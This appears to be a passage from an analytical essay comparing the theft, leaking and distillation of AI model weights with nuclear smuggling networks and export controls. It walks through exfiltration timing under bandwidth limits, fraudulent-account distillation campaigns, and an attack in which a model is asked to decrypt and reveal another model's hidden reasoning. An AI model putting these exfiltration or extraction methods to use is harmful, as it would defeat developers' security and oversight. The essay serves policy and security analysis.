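Nvidia argues that smuggling is self-defeating. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quotes its statement that diverted chips get no "service, support, or updates". Huang has called buying them a "dead end", which The Next Web (2026) interprets as an attempt both to reassure Washington and to discourage buyers. The argument has some force for very large data centres, where parts fail regularly and a buyer without a warranty has to find replacements.

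Buyers of smuggled chips do not seem to find support after the sale decisive. According to the Republic of Agora, chips need little or no such support. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* reports that the Financial Times found smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and that the banned B200 was widely available there. Reuters could not verify the figure, but the Financial Times report drew on sales contracts and company filings, and it is consistent with the large orders in the criminal cases.

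Khan's customers depended on their supplier far more than buyers of diverted chips do. Iran had to take its complaints about faulty parts back to the same middlemen, whereas a Chinese data centre with a faulty server can buy a replacement from another broker.

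## Model weights: theft, copying and publication

Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights needs no further deliveries, whereas a buyer of smuggled servers must return to a broker for every new machine.

Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, another word for weights, at one byte each. The file is 1.05 terabytes and fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. A network link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes a second, so sending the file takes:

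(1.05 × 10¹²) ÷ (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours

A thief could halve the time by rounding each weight to half a byte, though this would usually make the model's answers slightly worse.

A developer can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 1 gigabyte a day, the same file would take 1,050 days, or nearly three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, recommends building such limits into the hardware. Even an undetected intruder could then send data no faster than the hardware allowed.

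But the model's answers leave by the same route, so the limit must be high enough to let them through. If an average answer takes 2,000 bytes, or about 350 words, a limit of 1 gigabyte a day allows 500,000 answers. A service that gives 10 million answers a day needs a limit of 20 gigabytes, which would let a thief send out the weights in under two months. With the limit needed for a billion answers a day, a thief could send out the weights in half a day.

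Tight limits therefore suit unreleased models that only the developer's own staff use. A popular service can spread its traffic over many data centres, each with its own limit, but then more places hold a copy of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave. It also advises developers to watch for data hidden in ordinary-looking output.

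### Running a stolen model

The eight chips in an Nvidia H200 server have a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The example model takes up 1,050, so one server can hold it, with 78 gigabytes left for conversations in progress. If each conversation needs 1 gigabyte, the server can handle fewer than 80 at once, and 100,000 simultaneous conversations would need about 1,300 servers, or more than 10,000 chips. A well-designed service would not keep a full copy of the weights in every server, so it would need fewer chips, but still at least several hundred.

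Chip controls would therefore still limit a government that wanted to use a stolen model throughout its army or economy, but they would do little against a small team of hackers, who could rent the one server they needed.

Running a stolen model takes ordinary software engineering, which many companies already do with open-weight models, so a thief would not need the kind of skill that Libya's centrifuge technicians lacked. If a closed model has an unusual design, the thief would also need the developer's program for running it. But that program is far smaller than the weights, and an intruder who could reach the weights could probably take the program too.

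Centrifuge drawings show an engineer how to make the next machine, but a model's weights do not explain how its developer trained it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study by the American research institute RAND, examines how developers can protect their training know-how. This know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Khan acquired similar know-how about centrifuges at FDO, in addition to what he learned from the drawings.

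A rival who stole only the weights would have a model that newer ones would soon surpass. But the rival could train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks.

### Why seizure and surrender would fail

Officials at Taranto could stop Libya's centrifuge parts because there was a ship to divert and they knew the numbers of the five containers. Weights sent over the internet don't pass through customs, and encryption makes them look like any other traffic. Customs officers could still catch a courier with a drive, but only if someone told them whom to search.

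Seizing a drive of stolen model weights would achieve little unless it held the only copy, because a thief with a backup could replace the weights in a few hours. By contrast, Libya lost 2,208 centrifuge casings when cargo aboard the ship BBC China was seized, and a workshop would have had to machine each one again.

Nuclear inspectors can discover a theft by weighing the remaining uranium. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, so the only evidence may be the records of who opened the files and how much data left the building. A skilled intruder may be able to alter those records.

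Inspectors could check the centrifuges that Libya surrendered, but surrendering a file doesn't show that no other copies exist, as the Swiss learned when more copies of the Tinners' designs turned up. If a thief of model weights handed over every drive, investigators would still have only the thief's word that there were no other copies.

Informers would still be useful, because a thief may need helpers or customers. But they could not lead investigators to a shipment whose seizure would keep the goods from the buyer, as the sources who exposed Khan could.

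### Security before the theft

Developers therefore have to take most of their precautions before anyone makes the first copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how they could protect the weights. It covers 38 methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government agencies, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

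The report defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the first as protection against amateurs and the third as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders. The fifth is for a developer that state hackers have made a priority target, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from this level.

Developers do not publish which level they have reached, as the speaker in *Security* noted. RAND's 2026 study says only that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. They can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but there is no public evidence that any could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

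Insiders are a particular problem because some of them need access to do their jobs. Khan could read the German centrifuge documents because UCN had asked him to translate them. Engineers who train and repair models may likewise need to handle the weights. According to the talk, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, though the speaker expected them to confine the files increasingly to data centres. Developers can reduce the risk further by giving fewer people access, requiring two people to approve any copy, and letting other staff use the model without access to its files.

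These measures protect weights better than know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him, because documents are tiny compared with weights.

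### Leaks since 2023

The best-known leak of weights began with an authorised release. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already downloading the files from one another's computers through BitTorrent, so there was no central copy to remove. A few months later Meta published the weights of the next version.

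In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, whose answers resembled those of models made by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. He did not demand its removal but suggested that the uploader credit the company. The resemblance helped outsiders identify the model, but they could not make that comparison if a thief used stolen weights privately.

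In both cases, people outside the developer already had the weights, and neither model was the most capable of its time. No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer might never notice a theft and would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen weights would also want to keep its access secret.

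### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has published. Companies publish weights to attract users and outside programmers, and customers can then run the model on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model in ways they cannot examine a closed one. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

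Open-weight models can catch up with closed ones quickly. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos that spring, so the lag in hacking ability was about six months. The comparison covers only that ability, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours stricter controls on China. American closed models were still generally more powerful than Chinese ones that September, though also more expensive, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* (The Straits Times).

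If open models are only about six months behind closed ones, a thief who can wait gains little by stealing a closed model. The delay can still help defenders, who can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get an open model of similar ability. A government that wanted the best available model for its hackers would have a reason not to wait.

Restricting open-weight models is politically difficult because many American companies use them. In July 2026, dozens of startups urged the Trump administration to be cautious about banning or strictly limiting the use of foreign models, and to consider such measures only for government use. A ban would also leave existing copies in place, including those outside the United States.

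### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation can give a competitor some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. The competitor sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student may learn from the teacher's final answers, its reasoning or its judgements about which of several answers is best. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

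The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the alleged total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West.

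Anthropic says the developers used proxy services that resell access to Claude, because it does not sell Claude in China. One such service allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Like Khan's shell companies, the accounts were easy to replace, and when Anthropic banned one, another took over. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might make legitimately.

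The pattern across accounts was easier to recognise. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of near-identical requests, all aimed at a few valuable skills such as coding. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce worked examples for training a student model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

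Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence", partly by tracing technical data to particular DeepSeek researchers and matching it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished data. Anthropic's evidence that the companies collected answers is also stronger than its evidence of how much those answers improved their models.

Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented any of this. Assuming 4,000 bytes of text per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total 64 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of the size of the example model's weights, and all of it would have left as ordinary answers to customers.

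### Hidden reasoning

The accused developers have reportedly tried to obtain a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI hides these steps because they can contain useful information that the final answer omits. It sends the user's software an encrypted record of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that the model can continue.

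In July 2026 someone tried to use this feature to extract the reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one method was to take an encrypted record from one conversation and ask a model in another to reveal its contents. OpenAI's system could decrypt the record for the model, so the attackers did not have to break the encryption. Independent researchers showed that this approach worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text.

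OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. It did not disclose how many users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded. Anthropic made a similar accusation in September. It also said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

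OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (a November 2026 post) reports that new safeguards cut the average success rate of one such attack from 54.0 per cent to 0.2 per cent. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated tests, and real attackers may find other methods. OpenAI also takes action against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

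Hiding the reasoning may offer only modest protection. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and one on the summaries that ordinary users see. OKDiario reports that the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the version trained on summaries did better.

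Distillation also worries both companies because a student model may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless programming answers may learn skills that also help in cyberattacks. Blocking dangerous requests to the teacher therefore does not fully solve the problem.

### What the accused companies replied

| Accusation in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Reply |
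|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude (February) | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | No public response at first |
| The largest known distillation campaign against Anthropic (June) | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | No response to Global Times by publication |
| Making the model Kimi K3 by distillation (July) | US officials | Moonshot | Denied |
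| Industrial-scale distillation since at least late 2024 (September) | FBI, NSA and the US cyber defence agency | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Moonshot declined to comment; the Chinese government called the claims groundless |

TechInformed reported in February that the three companies had not commented, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the same of Alibaba in June. Silence is not an admission, since a company may have legal reasons not to comment.

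Moonshot's denial concerned Kimi K3 specifically. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI later described a surge of requests on 24 and 25 July, but these came after Shen's article about the finished model, so they cannot explain how Moonshot made it. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came early enough to have contributed, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

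The September advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. It also described a cheaper method, in which companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developer teams, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

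The ministry is right that the technique is common and lawful in itself. But its reply does not address the alleged false accounts, or the stolen payment cards and login details that Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* lists among the methods Anthropic has described. Using stolen cards is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. The law is less clear when a customer pays honestly but breaks the terms of service by training a competing model. Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as being about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

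Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs advanced chips to do it on a large scale. This is only partly convincing, since the teacher model's owner supplies the computing power that produces the answers, and training a student model on them would take relatively little. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion or so that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch. Chip controls do more to limit the initial training that makes the student capable, and any later training in which it is trained on tasks the teacher generated.

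### The weights control that BIS never enforced

In January 2025 BIS created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on its control list for the weights of advanced AI models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). An H100 can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would take about three months to reach the threshold.

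The threshold measured the work of training, which engineers estimate as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. If the example model used all its 1.05 trillion parameters on every token, it would cross the threshold at:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If this one used 32 billion parameters per token, it would have to be trained on about 520 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Two sets of weights of the same size could therefore differ in legal status.

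The control also had wide exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that it did not apply to open-weight models or to closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Developers that stored the most advanced American weights abroad would have had to meet strict security conditions.

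BIS also addressed customers who train a model on rented chips and then take the weights abroad. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag for cloud companies that help train a covered model for certain foreign-owned customers. Faegre Drinker notes that the red flag was aimed at American cloud companies whose customers might pass the weights to a foreign parent.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler told BIS officials not to enforce it.

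The text stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote-access rule in November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury observed that, until then, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the text. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed ECCN 4E091 and a related provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

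A licence requirement would give officials a legal basis for stopping a willing transfer. The Dutch government had no such basis when it asked two companies not to send steel tubes to Pakistan. Without a control on weights, a developer might be able to sell a closed model to a foreign military contractor without breaking a specific ban, though other export rules could still apply. Removing the control may also have left a gap within the United States. The November rule covers chips exported to foreign data centres, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company's American subsidiary that trains a model in the United States and sends the weights to its parent.

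The control would have been much less effective against theft, because thieves do not apply for licences and American law already punishes computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets. An export charge might lengthen a thief's sentence, but it would not recover the stolen weights. Officials would also have had trouble detecting illegal transfers, because there is no cargo to inspect.

The control would also have steadily narrowed as open-weight models improved, because it exempted any closed model that the best open one had overtaken. With open models about six months behind, a closed model might need a licence for only that long. Distillation would have weakened the control further, since a student model can acquire some of a covered model's abilities without using 10²⁶ operations in its own training. Because BIS never enforced the control, there is no record of how much it would have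 cost companies or whether it would have stopped any transfers.

Its most useful part was probably the security conditions, which would have applied before a thief made the first copy. But they covered only weights that developers stored abroad. A security requirement for data centres inside the United States would protect more of the leading models and would not depend on anyone applying for an export licence.
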